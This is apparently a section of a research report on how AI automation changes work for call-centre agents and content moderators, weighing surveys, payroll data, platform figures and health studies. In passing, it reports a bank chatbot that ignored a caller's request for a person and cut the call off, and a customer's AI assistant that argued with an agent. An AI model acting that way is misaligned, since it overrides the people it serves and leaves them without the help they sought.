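Trainees lost practice to machines before modern AI. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes how this happened in surgery. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees take part. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon do nearly everything alone, and many trainees in the study mostly watched. A minority became skilled anyway by specialising early, rehearsing on simulators and with videos, and finding chances to operate with little supervision.

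The robot reduced trainees' practice by making their help unnecessary, even though it didn't do the operations by itself. A chatbot could do the same to new agents, because they are hired partly to answer the easy calls.

### When AI helps beginners learn

AI that assists beginners without taking over their cases may benefit them. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor then did unaided. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of colonoscopies, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also found more of the flat growths that are easy to overlook, and seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because the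 AI's frequent alerts had taught them to look closely.

With three doctors in each group, one gifted trainee could account for much of the gap, however many patients they examined. Still, the result counts against the idea that help from AI necessarily stops beginners from learning. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found similar evidence in technical support. At times when the AI assistant failed without warning, agents who had used it for a while still worked faster than they had before getting it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. In both examples, though, beginners still handled the easy cases.

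### Fewer jobs for beginners

Beginners also need someone to hire them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI, which include customer service. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations had fallen since late 2022 by 13 percent relative to less exposed work.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes newer payroll evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. Call centres need both kinds of knowledge, because an agent can reset a password by following instructions but needs experience to calm a caller who has lost his savings.

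These figures are consistent with the idea that AI takes the easy cases, so employers want experienced people for the rest. They don't prove it, because payroll records show who has a job but not which calls a chatbot answered. Employers may also be hiring fewer young people because the economy is weak, or because they expect AI to improve.

If this explanation is right, employers have a problem that none can easily solve alone. A bank can hire agents who learned the job elsewhere, but if every bank does this, experienced agents will eventually run short. A bank that trains beginners risks losing them to competitors as soon as they become useful.

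### Reserved cases and simulators

The most common proposal is to keep some practice free of AI. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to regularly work through cases without AI, much as the US aviation regulator advises pilots to fly with the autopilot off. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest scheduling periods with the AI off, in real work or simulation, and recording separately how well staff do with and without it. Singh and colleagues recommend tracking workers' skill on tasks withheld from AI, so the same tasks could provide both practice and a test.

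There seem to be no trials of whether such sessions preserve skill after AI arrives, but the Polish study gives reason to doubt that a few would be enough. Its doctors worked without AI nearly half the time, far more than most of these proposals would require, though less than Bauer's skill-upkeep formula gives for radiologists. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, an occasional AI-free day would probably not have prevented it. If the rate fell because the doctors paid less attention, rather than because they lost ability, more practice may be the wrong remedy.

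Nash and colleagues suggest teaching beginners with lists of selected normal X-rays, or having them give a second report on X-rays that the AI has called normal. Teaching lists have an advantage because the supervisor already knows the answers, whereas a trainee who agrees with the AI on a second report won't learn whether both were wrong.

Simulators have had more testing. Rishad Khan and colleagues (2018) reviewed 18 trials of virtual-reality training in endoscopy, which includes colonoscopy. Beginners who used a simulator did better than those with no training, but there wasn't enough evidence to recommend simulators as a replacement for practice on patients. A simulated call might likewise teach a new agent the bank's software and rules before she speaks to real customers.

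Reserving real calls for beginners may take little staff time, since each beginner needs them only briefly. If the invented call centre hired two agents a month and gave each of them 60 easy calls a day for 20 working days, they would handle 2,400 calls, or 4 percent of those the chatbot would otherwise take. At the usual four minutes a call, that is 160 hours of work. Beginners are slower, so it would take longer, but the calls would still get answered while they learned.

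## Surveys and operating records from contact centres

Companies rarely publish their call centres' operating records, so most of what outsiders know about agents' work since AI arrived comes from asking the agents.

### Complaints before and after AI

Between September and November 2025, the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers, some at centres with AI and some at centres without it. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports that workers remembered an average of 8.55 customer complaints a day before AI and 10.08 after, a rise of 18 percent. Among the respondents, 63.1 percent had received complaints caused by the AI, and 60.8 percent said their working conditions had got worse. Only 1.5 percent said management had consulted workers about introducing AI.

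Several of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if about 130 workers answered, so the rest probably worked at centres without AI. Even if the institute had chosen people at random, the 60.8 percent would have a margin of error of about eight points in a group that size. Unhappy workers may also be more likely to answer a union's survey.

The evidence for a rise in complaints depends on agents' memories. Many Korean companies brought in AI in 2023 or 2024, and few people can recall how many complaints they took on an ordinary day two years ago. An agent who resents the AI may remember the time before it as calmer than it was. But the survey also missed agents who had already quit, and they may have had the worst experiences.

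The survey is better evidence that complaints about AI are common, because agents don't need a good memory to know that callers are angry about the bot. The institute could also compare current complaints at centres with and without AI. This would avoid relying on agents' memories, though the two kinds of centre may differ in other ways.

An 18 percent rise could come entirely from agents spending more of each hour on difficult calls. In the invented call centre, removing the easy calls raised abuse per hour by a third, although callers were no angrier. But the complaints about AI itself suggest that some of the anger is new.

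### Fewer calls, but longer ones

The same survey found that workers handled fewer calls a day after AI arrived and that the average call grew longer, according to *What AI overtaking jobs looks like*, a March 2026 Korea Times article based on 15 interviews by its sister newspaper, the Hankook Ilbo. One interviewee, who handles loan inquiries at Hana Bank, said agents used to take about 200 calls a day and now take 120 to 130, each two to three times as long.

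These numbers are not quite consistent. If 200 calls filled the day, 125 calls in the same hours could average at most 1.6 times the old length. Agents may have had gaps between calls before, or may work longer now, or she may remember the longest calls best. If the survey's complaint figures applied to her bank, complaints would have risen from about four to eight per 100 calls, but the daily total would have risen by less than a fifth.

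Some of her longest calls come from older customers who need help downloading the bank's app and finding the right button. These calls can take up to an hour, even without any abuse. She said the company sees only that each agent takes fewer calls, and so decides it needs fewer agents.

### How automation makes new calls

An agent at a credit card company told the Hankook Ilbo that about one call in four now opens with a complaint about the AI. An agent at the National Tax Service can see what a taxpayer said to the AI but often can't work out what he wanted, and he gets angry when she asks him to start again. A short, accurate summary from the AI might prevent some of these arguments.

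Customers have also found ways round the AI. The card company connects callers quickly if they choose the option for a lost card, so people with other problems choose it too. The agent has noticed a sharp increase in reported lost cards since the AI was introduced.

Some AI systems create extra calls for human agents. An agent at KB Kookmin Bank said that on Mondays, the busiest day, the AI sends customers messages about minor matters such as dormant accounts, and many ring to ask about them. Bizhankook's *Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs* describes a car insurer whose bot phones customers about three times to check the details of an accident. Customers who miss the calls often ring back and reach a person, who has to explain why the bot phoned.

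Customers' own AI assistants also add work, and some argue with the human agent. In December 2026, The Korea Times described an assistant that offered to verify its user's identity. When the bank's agent, Kim Ji-hyun, explained why it couldn't, the assistant asked the bank to phone the user instead. Kim made the call while her other callers waited.

Korean public offices have similar trouble, according to Edaily's *챗GPT는 아니라던데?" 따지고…'AI 비서' 시켜 무한 전화 민원* (2026). People use AI assistants to make repeated complaint calls, and one Seoul resident used a chatbot's answer to argue with an official who had rejected his incomplete subsidy application.

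These calls would make an agent's job harder even if her employer had no AI. Someone comparing surveys from 2023 and 2026 could easily blame the employer's chatbot for the calls. Kim Ae-ra of the Korean Women's Development Institute calls the wider pattern "patchwork labor", in which people piece together the fragments of a job that AI can't handle.

### What American agents were asked

The largest survey in this field covered nearly 3,000 American call-centre workers who belonged to the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues reported the results in *AI in contact centers* (2023). Salaam, the union's secretary-treasurer, summarised them for US senators in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*.

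Most respondents said automated feedback on their calls worsened their stress. Similar shares said it didn't make the work fairer, easier or more interesting. Agents also told the union that the software sometimes recommended solutions that broke company policy, so they could get into trouble for following its advice. But tools for finding information and for training were associated with higher job satisfaction.

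These findings mainly concern software that watches, coaches or assists agents, and they reveal little about what happens when a chatbot takes the easy calls. The survey also dates from 2023, when many companies had not yet introduced the current kind of chatbot. In *Activist Alert! Help Fight AI*, CWA invites telecom workers to take a newer survey by Doellgast and O'Brady, which may cover deflection in more depth. But CWA reported that a local union officer still relied on the 2023 results when he testified to Congress in 2026.

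O'Brady thinks deflection is making the job worse. He told Isaacs (2026) in *Angry callers, complex calls* that because AI handles the simple requests, most of the calls agents take are now the complicated ones that make customers angry. He also sees many workers on medication and more of them taking stress leave.

O'Brady has studied call centres for years, so his account deserves more weight than a trade magazine's. But he gave no figures in the interview, and he mentioned other causes of stress, including constant monitoring and having to keep telling customers to use the company's AI even when it has problems. Sending an angry caller back to a bot that couldn't help him will probably make him angrier, and better routing wouldn't solve this as long as the company requires agents to do it.

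### When software scores the calls

Monitoring can also lower agents' pay when their cases get harder. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report a November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 percent of agents had their voices constantly recorded, typically with software that analyses the emotional tone of a call. Union representatives at eight centres said the resulting scores could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 percent.

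Suppose such software gives password calls an average of 80 points out of 100 and disputed payments an average of 60. An agent who takes six password calls for every four disputed payments averages 72. When a chatbot takes over the password calls, her average drops to 60, although she handles disputed payments as well as before. A fair system would compare her only with agents who take the same kinds of calls.

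Some British workers have seen unexplained drops in their scores since the scoring software arrived. Pannini and Benassi don't test whether a change in case mix caused the drops. Managers and software developers usually say that the software scores only the technical content of a call, but workers suspect that it also penalises accents or tone. Workers resented the software less where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

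In Korea, team leaders used to judge an agent on two or three recorded calls. The Korea Times reports that at some companies, AI now scores the calls, and the results affect pay. It checks how often agents use phrases such as "That must have been inconvenient". In one case it deducted points because it misidentified the number 18 as a swear word.

How managers use the scores seems to matter as much as the scores' accuracy. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, found that workers could put the AI's feedback in context when employers used it for coaching, but that it felt arbitrary when employers used it to evaluate them. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe interviewed 34 telecom call-centre workers in Britain and Greece for *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (2026). The workers blamed management and the business model more than the technology.

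### An assistant that stops when the call gets difficult

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 agents at a Chinese power company for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*. An AI assistant transcribed calls, filled in forms and flagged customers' emotions. The agents still took every call, so the study is about AI that helps agents rather than AI that takes the easy cases.

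Agents valued the transcripts when customers gave an address or an ID number too fast. One agent whose headset failed kept serving a customer by reading the transcript. But the AI worked worst on the calls where agents most needed it. If a customer was upset and the call lasted over half an hour, the transcript might stop after 10 or 15 minutes. The AI also worked poorly with strong accents and with one customer's questions about more than 20 electricity meters. It often flagged normal speaking volume as a bad attitude, so most agents ignored its emotion warnings.

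Qin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI had reduced or increased the psychological burden overall. The study covered only 13 people from a single centre, so it can't show how common these problems are. But it suggests that a company should test an assistant on long, heated calls before relying on it to support agents who take little else.

### Too few people for the same calls

Staff cuts can make callers angrier even if the mix of calls stays the same. Suppose 60 callers an hour ring a small centre, and each call takes ten minutes on average. The centre needs ten agents just to keep up. Because calls arrive at random, it needs a few more to keep waiting times short. The table uses Erlang C, the standard formula for planning call centres, which assumes that nobody hangs up while waiting.

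| Agents on duty | Average wait for a caller | Free time per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 26 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 11 | 6 minutes 49 seconds | 5 minutes |

If the centre went from 14 agents to 11, callers would wait about 16 times as long and each agent would lose two-thirds of her free time between calls. She would deal with more angry callers and have less time to recover, just as she would if AI had taken her easy calls.

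The Korea Student Aid Foundation, a public body, planned a cut of about this size. Bizhankook reports that seven months after fully introducing AI, the foundation proposed reducing its call-centre staff from 199 to 148 and moving most of the work from Seoul to Daegu. The foundation had announced that AI dealt with 91.5 percent of customers without a human agent. But this figure comes from automated outgoing calls to people behind on their student loans, so it is a poor guide to how many incoming calls the AI can handle.

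The threat of job cuts itself puts a strain on agents. At the end of 2023, two contractors for a Korean bank told about 240 agents that they would lose their jobs to AI, then kept them on after protests. Some Korean agents had also corrected transcripts of their calls, which companies then used to train the AI. "I just trained AI to take my place with my own mouth," one told the Hankook Ilbo.

Even working from home can add to the insecurity. *Spatial Control, Precarity, and Union Resistance in Digital Remote Work*, a study of American and Canadian call centres, finds that remote work gave managers new forms of control over workers, because many of them wanted to keep working from home.

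To separate these causes, researchers surveying agents would need to ask each one how many of her calls were difficult, how many callers complained about a bot, how long she had between calls, whether software affected her pay and whether she feared losing her job. They could then compare agents who had similar calls but different monitoring, or the reverse.

### Handling time and abandoned calls

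The most common operating figure is average handling time, which covers the call and any paperwork afterwards. ICMI says it is rising where companies have successfully introduced AI. Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, reports that South African industry leaders also say the remaining problems take longer.

As in the invented call centre, average call length rises because the short calls have gone, so a manager who wants to know whether disputed payments have become harder has to compare calls about disputed payments before and after the change. Even that comparison can be misleading. At the Korean card company, customers with other problems choose the lost-card option, so the records probably show a surge in lost cards, with some unusually long calls.

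Records can also make a bot look more successful than it is if a company counts every call that ends without an agent as settled. A reporter for the Hankook Ilbo phoned a securities firm to get a balance certificate. The AI offered to check the balance instead and ignored a request for a person, and the call was cut off after eight minutes. In another call, a credit card customer gave up on the company's AI before she could compare loans, and took a more expensive loan elsewhere.

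A count of repeat contacts would include a second call from the reporter but would miss the woman who gave up. A company could find people like her by phoning a random sample of customers whose calls ended with the bot and asking whether they got what they wanted. In the Korean federation's survey of 706 people who had used call-centre AI, 40.8 percent said it hadn't helped resolve their problem and 35 percent said it had.

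### Self-service before chatbots

Older research on websites shows that self-service doesn't always reduce calls. In 2010, Dennis Campbell and Frances Frei found that customers who took up online banking used cash machines and automated phone menus less, but used branches and call centres more. In 2012, Anuj Kumar and Rahul Telang studied a US health insurer's website and found that customers phoned about 14 percent more after they started using it. The website reduced calls about simple facts but increased calls about information open to interpretation.

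A customer who checks her claim online may see a charge she doesn't understand and ring to ask about it. Without the website, she might never have noticed the charge. The website can therefore create a call that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and that call is harder to handle than a request for a balance. The effect may be smaller today because chatbots, unlike most websites, can answer follow-up questions.

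### Klarna's figures

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known firm to have automated customer service. Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* reports that Klarna replaced a 700-person department with AI in 2023, then rehired a handful of people because AI handled problems such as identity theft less well than people did. It adds that Klarna saved money but customer satisfaction fell.

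Klarna announced in February 2024 that its new AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and done the work of 700 full-time agents, which isn't the same as replacing 700 employees. The company said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, and that the time taken to resolve problems fell from 11 minutes to less than two. In 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that too much attention to cost had lowered quality.

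The drop from 11 minutes to two probably overstates how much faster the AI is. If it took mainly the quick chats, its average would be low even at the same working speed as a person. Equal satisfaction is also less impressive if the AI had the easier customers. The announcement gave no figures for the third of chats that people kept, so it can't show whether those chats became longer or angrier, or whether the agents took more sick leave. Alibaba's trial is much more informative because it measured the chats that people kept and had a comparison group without the AI.

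### Why industry figures are weak

Companies that sell AI choose which customers to present as successes, often decide what counts as a resolved call, and rarely have a comparison group. Surveys by consultancies and recruiters can mislead for other reasons.

ZDNet Korea's *AI가 고객센터 상담원 일자리 뺏을 줄 알았는데* (2026) reports on a survey by Remember & Company, a Korean business-networking firm. Among companies that had introduced AI in customer service, 18 percent had cut staff, 29 percent had added staff and 45 percent had moved people to other work. The survey counts companies rather than jobs, so the total number of jobs could have fallen even though more companies added staff than cut staff. If two firms each hire five agents and a third dismisses 500, for example, 490 jobs are lost. In the same survey, half of customers still asked for a human agent, according to Edaily.

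The consultancy Gartner predicts that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Klarna's experience makes this plausible, but a prediction isn't evidence of what has happened, and Gartner sells advice to companies making these staffing decisions.

### Jobs, resignations and pay

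Call-centre employment has fallen by much less than some companies' automation rates would lead one to expect. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that worldwide employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The fall began in rich countries at about the time chatbots spread, but the timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. Some individual centres may also have made deep cuts even though the global decline is small.

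ICMI puts normal staff turnover at 30 to 45 percent a year. A single centre would have trouble confirming the faster resignations that ICMI describes. In a centre with 200 agents, each with a 35 percent chance of leaving in a year, 70 will leave on average, but anything from 57 to 83 would be unremarkable, so a rise to 80 could easily be chance. A company with 4,000 agents would expect 1,400 to leave, give or take about 60, so it could be confident that a rise to 1,600 was not due to chance.

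It would still need to know why the agents left. To find out, a large company could introduce the chatbot at its centres in random order, keep staffing and monitoring the same for a while, and compare resignations. It should also compare sick leave, because agents who can't find another job may stay and fall ill instead. Revelio's figures suggest that leaving is costly for many. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of those who left call centres went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

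People who sell automation often promise better pay for the workers who stay. Value the Markets quotes Gadi Shamia of the software company Replicant, who predicts that there will be fewer agents but that they will be "better trained and better paid". In Autor and Thompson's model, that could happen if the remaining work requires more expertise. Checking the prediction would require a company to publish what the same agents earned, including bonuses, before and after it introduced a chatbot.

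### Limits on monitoring

Union contracts address some of these problems. Salaam says that CWA contracts require managers to give notice before they monitor calls and to use what they hear for coaching rather than discipline. The contracts also guarantee time between calls to resolve complex issues and do paperwork. This time is the most relevant protection against a concentration of hard calls, since it could restore some of the slack agents lost with the easy ones. Agents who spend it on paperwork, however, get little rest.

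O'Brady told Isaacs about an agreement that bars managers from using keyword searches to track calls. His team also studied cases in Germany and Italy where employers could monitor teams but not individuals. He said managers often accepted this, partly because it lowered the costs of unhealthy work.

Some evidence suggests that such limits help. In *Collective Voice and Worker Well‐being*, O'Brady and Doellgast used survey data from 1,894 American call-centre workers, along with interviews and focus groups. They found that effective unions could reduce emotional exhaustion by making monitoring fairer and more focused on coaching. O'Brady, Doellgast and Starcevic (2025) compared telecom call centres in Canada, the United States and Germany, and found less intense monitoring and less discipline where workers had a strong collective voice.

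Neither study randomly assigned unions to workplaces, and employers with strong unions may have been better to work for anyway. Both also concern monitoring, so they can't show whether a pause after each hard call prevents exhaustion.

### The right to end a call

Korean law deals with customer abuse more directly. Since October 2018, employers have had to ask customers not to abuse staff, write a manual for difficult situations and train workers to use it. If abuse harms a worker's health or is clearly likely to, Article 41 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the employer to act. The employer may have to let the worker stop work temporarily, give her a longer break, or help her get counselling or take legal action. She can demand these measures without being punished for it, but she has no right under the article to hang up on a customer herself unless the employer's manual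 allows it.

A campaign network checked how South Korean public bodies applied the emotional labour protection law in 2022. The press release *감정노동보호법률 5년, 공공기관 약 340여곳 전수조사* (2023), from the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (민주노총), reports that only 40.9 percent let workers stop work in a dangerous situation. But this percentage includes bodies that gave no answer, and about 150 bodies, many of them research institutes, had said the rules didn't apply to them. Of the 186 that did answer, 140 (75 percent) had a rule allowing this.

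Workers may have a rule and still be unable to use it. When the network presented its results, a union representative from a cancer hospital said that many cases ended with an incident report and nothing more. A casino dealer said that he and his colleagues could rarely get away from abusive customers because nobody was available to cover for them. A call centre that has cut its staff too far would have the same problem. *감정노동자보호법 시행 5년, 콜센터 노동자 실태조사 2년, 일터는 달라지지 않았다* (조, 2023) reported that call-centre unions marked the law's fifth anniversary by saying that their workplaces hadn't changed.

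In August 2026, Korea's labour ministry recommended a simpler rule, that its own staff spend no more than 20 minutes on a complaint, according to *도 넘은 악성민원에… ‘20분 응대’ 보호막* (이, 2026). A time limit spares workers from deciding whether a caller is abusive enough to cut off. But at a bank, it would also cut off an older customer who needs an hour to install the app, and an AI assistant could call again after reaching the limit.

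Japan has also begun to regulate what it calls customer harassment. A Tokyo ordinance that took effect in April 2025 forbids it but sets no penalties, and a national law requires employers to take measures against it from October 2026. It is too early to know whether the national law has helped. A company with several call centres could learn more by giving agents at a randomly chosen half of the centres the right to hang up, then comparing sick leave and resignations between the two groups a year later.

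## Platform data, health surveys and testimony from content moderation

Content moderators can't avoid abusive material the way some call-centre agents can end an abusive call, because looking at it is their job. AI could spare them much of this material, or it could leave them with little else. Platforms publish many figures on what their software removes but very few on what people still have to look at.

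### How a post reaches a moderator

Platforms block known illegal files by their digital fingerprints, act automatically on posts that a classifier scores above a threshold, and leave many of the uncertain, reported and appealed posts to people. But finding a post and deciding what to do with it are separate steps, and software may do only one of them. For example, a moderator who removes a video flagged by a classifier still has to watch it. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) explains that the European Union's public database of moderation decisions records the two steps separately.

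### What the automated shares count

IT-Online reports TikTok's worldwide figures for late 2025 and early 2026. The table also includes TikTok's European figures from Global Dating Insights, the EU database's totals from the European Commission, and a figure for X that *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites from the company's 2024 report. The figure for Meta comes from *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

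| Platform and period | What the figure covers | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, October to December 2025 | 175.3 million removed videos | 87% |
| TikTok, January to March 2026 | 184.0 million removed videos | 97% |
| TikTok in the EU, July to December 2025 | About 112 million removed items, including comments and ads | 94% |
| Meta, June 2026 | Content review | About 50% |
| 367 platforms in the EU database, 180 days | 3.8 billion removals and other restrictions | 43% |
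| X, 2024 | Over 2 million posts removed for hate speech | 0.25% |

The number of videos that TikTok removed without automation fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million in a single quarter. Either TikTok moved a lot of work from people to software, or it changed what it counts as automated.

Between January and March 2026, TikTok also restored 8.8 million videos after further review, more than the 6.0 million it removed without automation. TikTok sends users' appeals to human moderators, so correcting the software's mistakes may now be a large part of their job. It is probably one of the less distressing parts, since these videos turned out to be allowed.

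None of these figures shows how many posts people looked at. The European Commission explains that EU law requires platforms to give a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. The database therefore has no record of a video that a moderator watches and leaves up. On X, users reported hate speech 66.9 million times, about 30 times the number of posts that the company removed for it. Several people may have reported the same post, and moderators may not have read every report, but moderators could easily have read many posts for each one they removed.

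The EU database also covers much more than social media. Two of the three most common violations in it are unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information, so the 43 percent is weak evidence about violent videos. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) adds that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but entered no fully automated decisions in the database.

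The figures are also a poor guide to accuracy. TikTok's (2026) data on the accuracy of its moderation include the share of removed videos that it later put back, which was under 5 percent in late 2025. This share misses wrongly removed videos whose owners didn't appeal and harmful videos that TikTok never removed.

### Whether people get the worst material

Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, write that automation mostly leaves moderators with "gray area" content, which doesn't clearly break a rule but can still do harm. They give no measurements of what moderators see. No published study appears to have compared moderators' exposure before and after automation. The closest evidence is TikTok's own report that its moderators removed 60 percent fewer graphic videos over the course of 2024.

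The pictures in one experiment show how the answer could go either way. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) used 32 pictures in a moderation exercise. Fourteen were upsetting and clearly broke the rules, ten were upsetting but debatable, and eight were harmless. A debatable picture might show someone threatened with a weapon but not visibly hurt.

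Software that removed only the 14 clear violations would leave 18 pictures, and the upsetting share would fall from 75 to 56 percent. If it also approved the eight harmless pictures, every picture left would be upsetting. In both cases, the number of upsetting pictures would fall from 24 to 10.

As with abusive calls, the share of severe posts in the queue can rise while their number falls. How many a moderator sees in a day also depends on how many colleagues share the queue. Platforms could settle whether moderators are seeing more of them by publishing how many posts of each severity a typical moderator opens per shift.

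### Surveys of moderators' distress

Most surveys of moderators' health use short questionnaires with a cut-off score that suggests a likely disorder. Ruth Spence and colleagues used the CORE-10 in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. It has ten questions about distress in the past week and is scored from 0 to 40, with a score of 13 or more associated with depression. Spence and DeMarco (2025) repeated the survey at a single company in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used separate questionnaires for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in *I've Seen Enough*.

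| Who answered | Likely depression | Likely PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues: 188 moderators, reached through professional networks and social media | 48% | Not measured |
| Spence and DeMarco: 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | 34% | Not measured |
| Gauthier and colleagues: 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | 49% | 26% |
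| Gauthier and colleagues: 19 moderators in the Seattle area | 42% | 26% |
| Gauthier and colleagues: 26 tech-support workers and data labellers in the Seattle area | 31% | 15% |

People traumatised by their work may be the most likely to answer such a survey. This is less of a problem at the single company, where four in five moderators answered. A smaller share of them had likely depression, but they were also younger, more often male and mostly in Asia, so the difference may have other causes. They may also have understated their distress, because the company's own staff passed on the survey link.

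Only Gauthier and colleagues had a comparison group, and the difference between the two groups' questionnaire results could be due to chance. The comparison workers weren't doing especially well either. For example, 38 percent of them drank at hazardous levels, compared with 11 percent of the moderators.

Trained interviewers also assessed both groups and found far less PTSD than the questionnaires suggested. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. So a headline that a quarter of moderators have PTSD could be a large exaggeration if it is based on a questionnaire alone.

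The interviewers rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the other workers', but much of that gap may come from the method. They rated symptoms only in people who had been through a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators qualified because of their work, whereas only one of the 26 other workers did, and the remaining 25 seem to have been scored as zero. The interviews are more informative about mood disorders such as depression, which three moderators and none of the other workers had at the time. That is weak evidence with so few people, and three months later the groups no longer clearly differed.

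### How much exposure matters

In both of Spence's surveys, moderators who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. In the survey of a single company, the gap was 4.7 points on the CORE-10. Gauthier and colleagues, however, found no clear link between distress and the number of hours a day moderators spent on such content.

These results are compatible. Most of the moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, perhaps because employers set limits, so there was little variation to study. Cutting such work from every day to once a month might do a lot for a moderator's health, even if cutting it from four hours a day to three does little. None of the surveys followed people whose exposure changed, so they can't show whether either cut would help.

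Working conditions also matter. In Spence and colleagues' first survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer clear once they accounted for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, heard how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. A company that replaces half a team with software may therefore reduce exposure but also remove colleagues who helped moderators cope with it.

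At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 89 moderators had moved there from customer support, and half of them said the move had improved their wellbeing. This suggests that looking at harmful posts isn't always worse than talking to angry customers in a call centre. However, moderators harmed by the move may already have left, and fewer than a third of moderators at the company saw distressing content every day.

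*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found few studies of these workers and little agreement on what to measure. In *Longitudinal Comparison of Psychological Outcomes of Professional Content Moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues followed 311 moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months. The researchers work for TaskUs, a contractor that employs moderators, and were studying the programme rather than automation. A similar study could test the effect of AI if it also recorded what was in each moderator's queue.

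### Diagnoses in court

In December 2024, The Guardian reported that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, Kenya, had diagnosed PTSD in 144 former Facebook moderators. They had worked for the contractor Samasource, and their lawyers filed the diagnoses in a case against Samasource and Meta.

A psychiatrist's diagnosis is better evidence about an individual than a questionnaire score, but these 144 people are weak evidence of how common PTSD is among moderators. They were among 185 people suing over harm from the job, and they volunteered for assessment. Moderators who felt fine had little reason to join the case. Some of the claimants' symptoms may also have come from losing their jobs or from earlier trauma, and the assessments included no comparison group of Kenyans in other low-paid work.

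The contrast with Seattle is still striking. Interviewers there diagnosed current PTSD in one of 19 moderators. Selection probably explains part of the difference, and working conditions might too, since more than half of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year. The Kenyan diagnoses also can't show how AI affects the job, because these moderators left before Meta began its current move to AI.

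Other cases support the claim that moderation can cause serious illness. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), a case report from a Barcelona hospital, describes a moderator with PTSD. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court's ruling that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work. In the United States, Meta paid $52 million to settle with moderators who had developed PTSD, according to *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026).

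### Replacing moderators at TikTok and Meta

TikTok and Meta have recently cut moderators as they turn to AI. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds of workers and that the platforms are also moving some of the work elsewhere. AI therefore doesn't account for every lost job. Some of the workers TikTok dismissed are fighting the decision, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

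The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta plans to replace more than 90 percent of the review workload, and only for certain kinds of content. Hutchinson's headline instead refers to replacing 90 percent of review staff. These shares could differ, because if the remaining tenth of posts took three times as long to review as the old average, people would still be doing 30 percent of the old hours.

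Meta employees told The Guardian that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). If a team lost two-thirds of its staff and the number of graphic videos in its queue fell by 60 percent, the drop TikTok reported for its own moderators' removals, each remaining moderator would see a fifth more graphic videos than before.

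Staff also said that the AI misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's reply that the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations in the company's latest tests.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 50 mistakes on clear posts and 50 on nuanced ones, while AI makes 20 and 67 on the same posts. The AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall but a third more on the nuanced posts. Employees who handle the nuanced posts would see the AI doing worse than people, but this wouldn't show in Meta's average. Meta could clear this up by publishing error rates by language and type of content.

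Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who observes that AI moderation traumatises nobody, yet critics object to it because of lost jobs and accountability. His point is fair for the posts that software handles alone, but people still moderate the rest. Moderators who lose their jobs are spared the content but also lose their income.

### Blurring and greyscale

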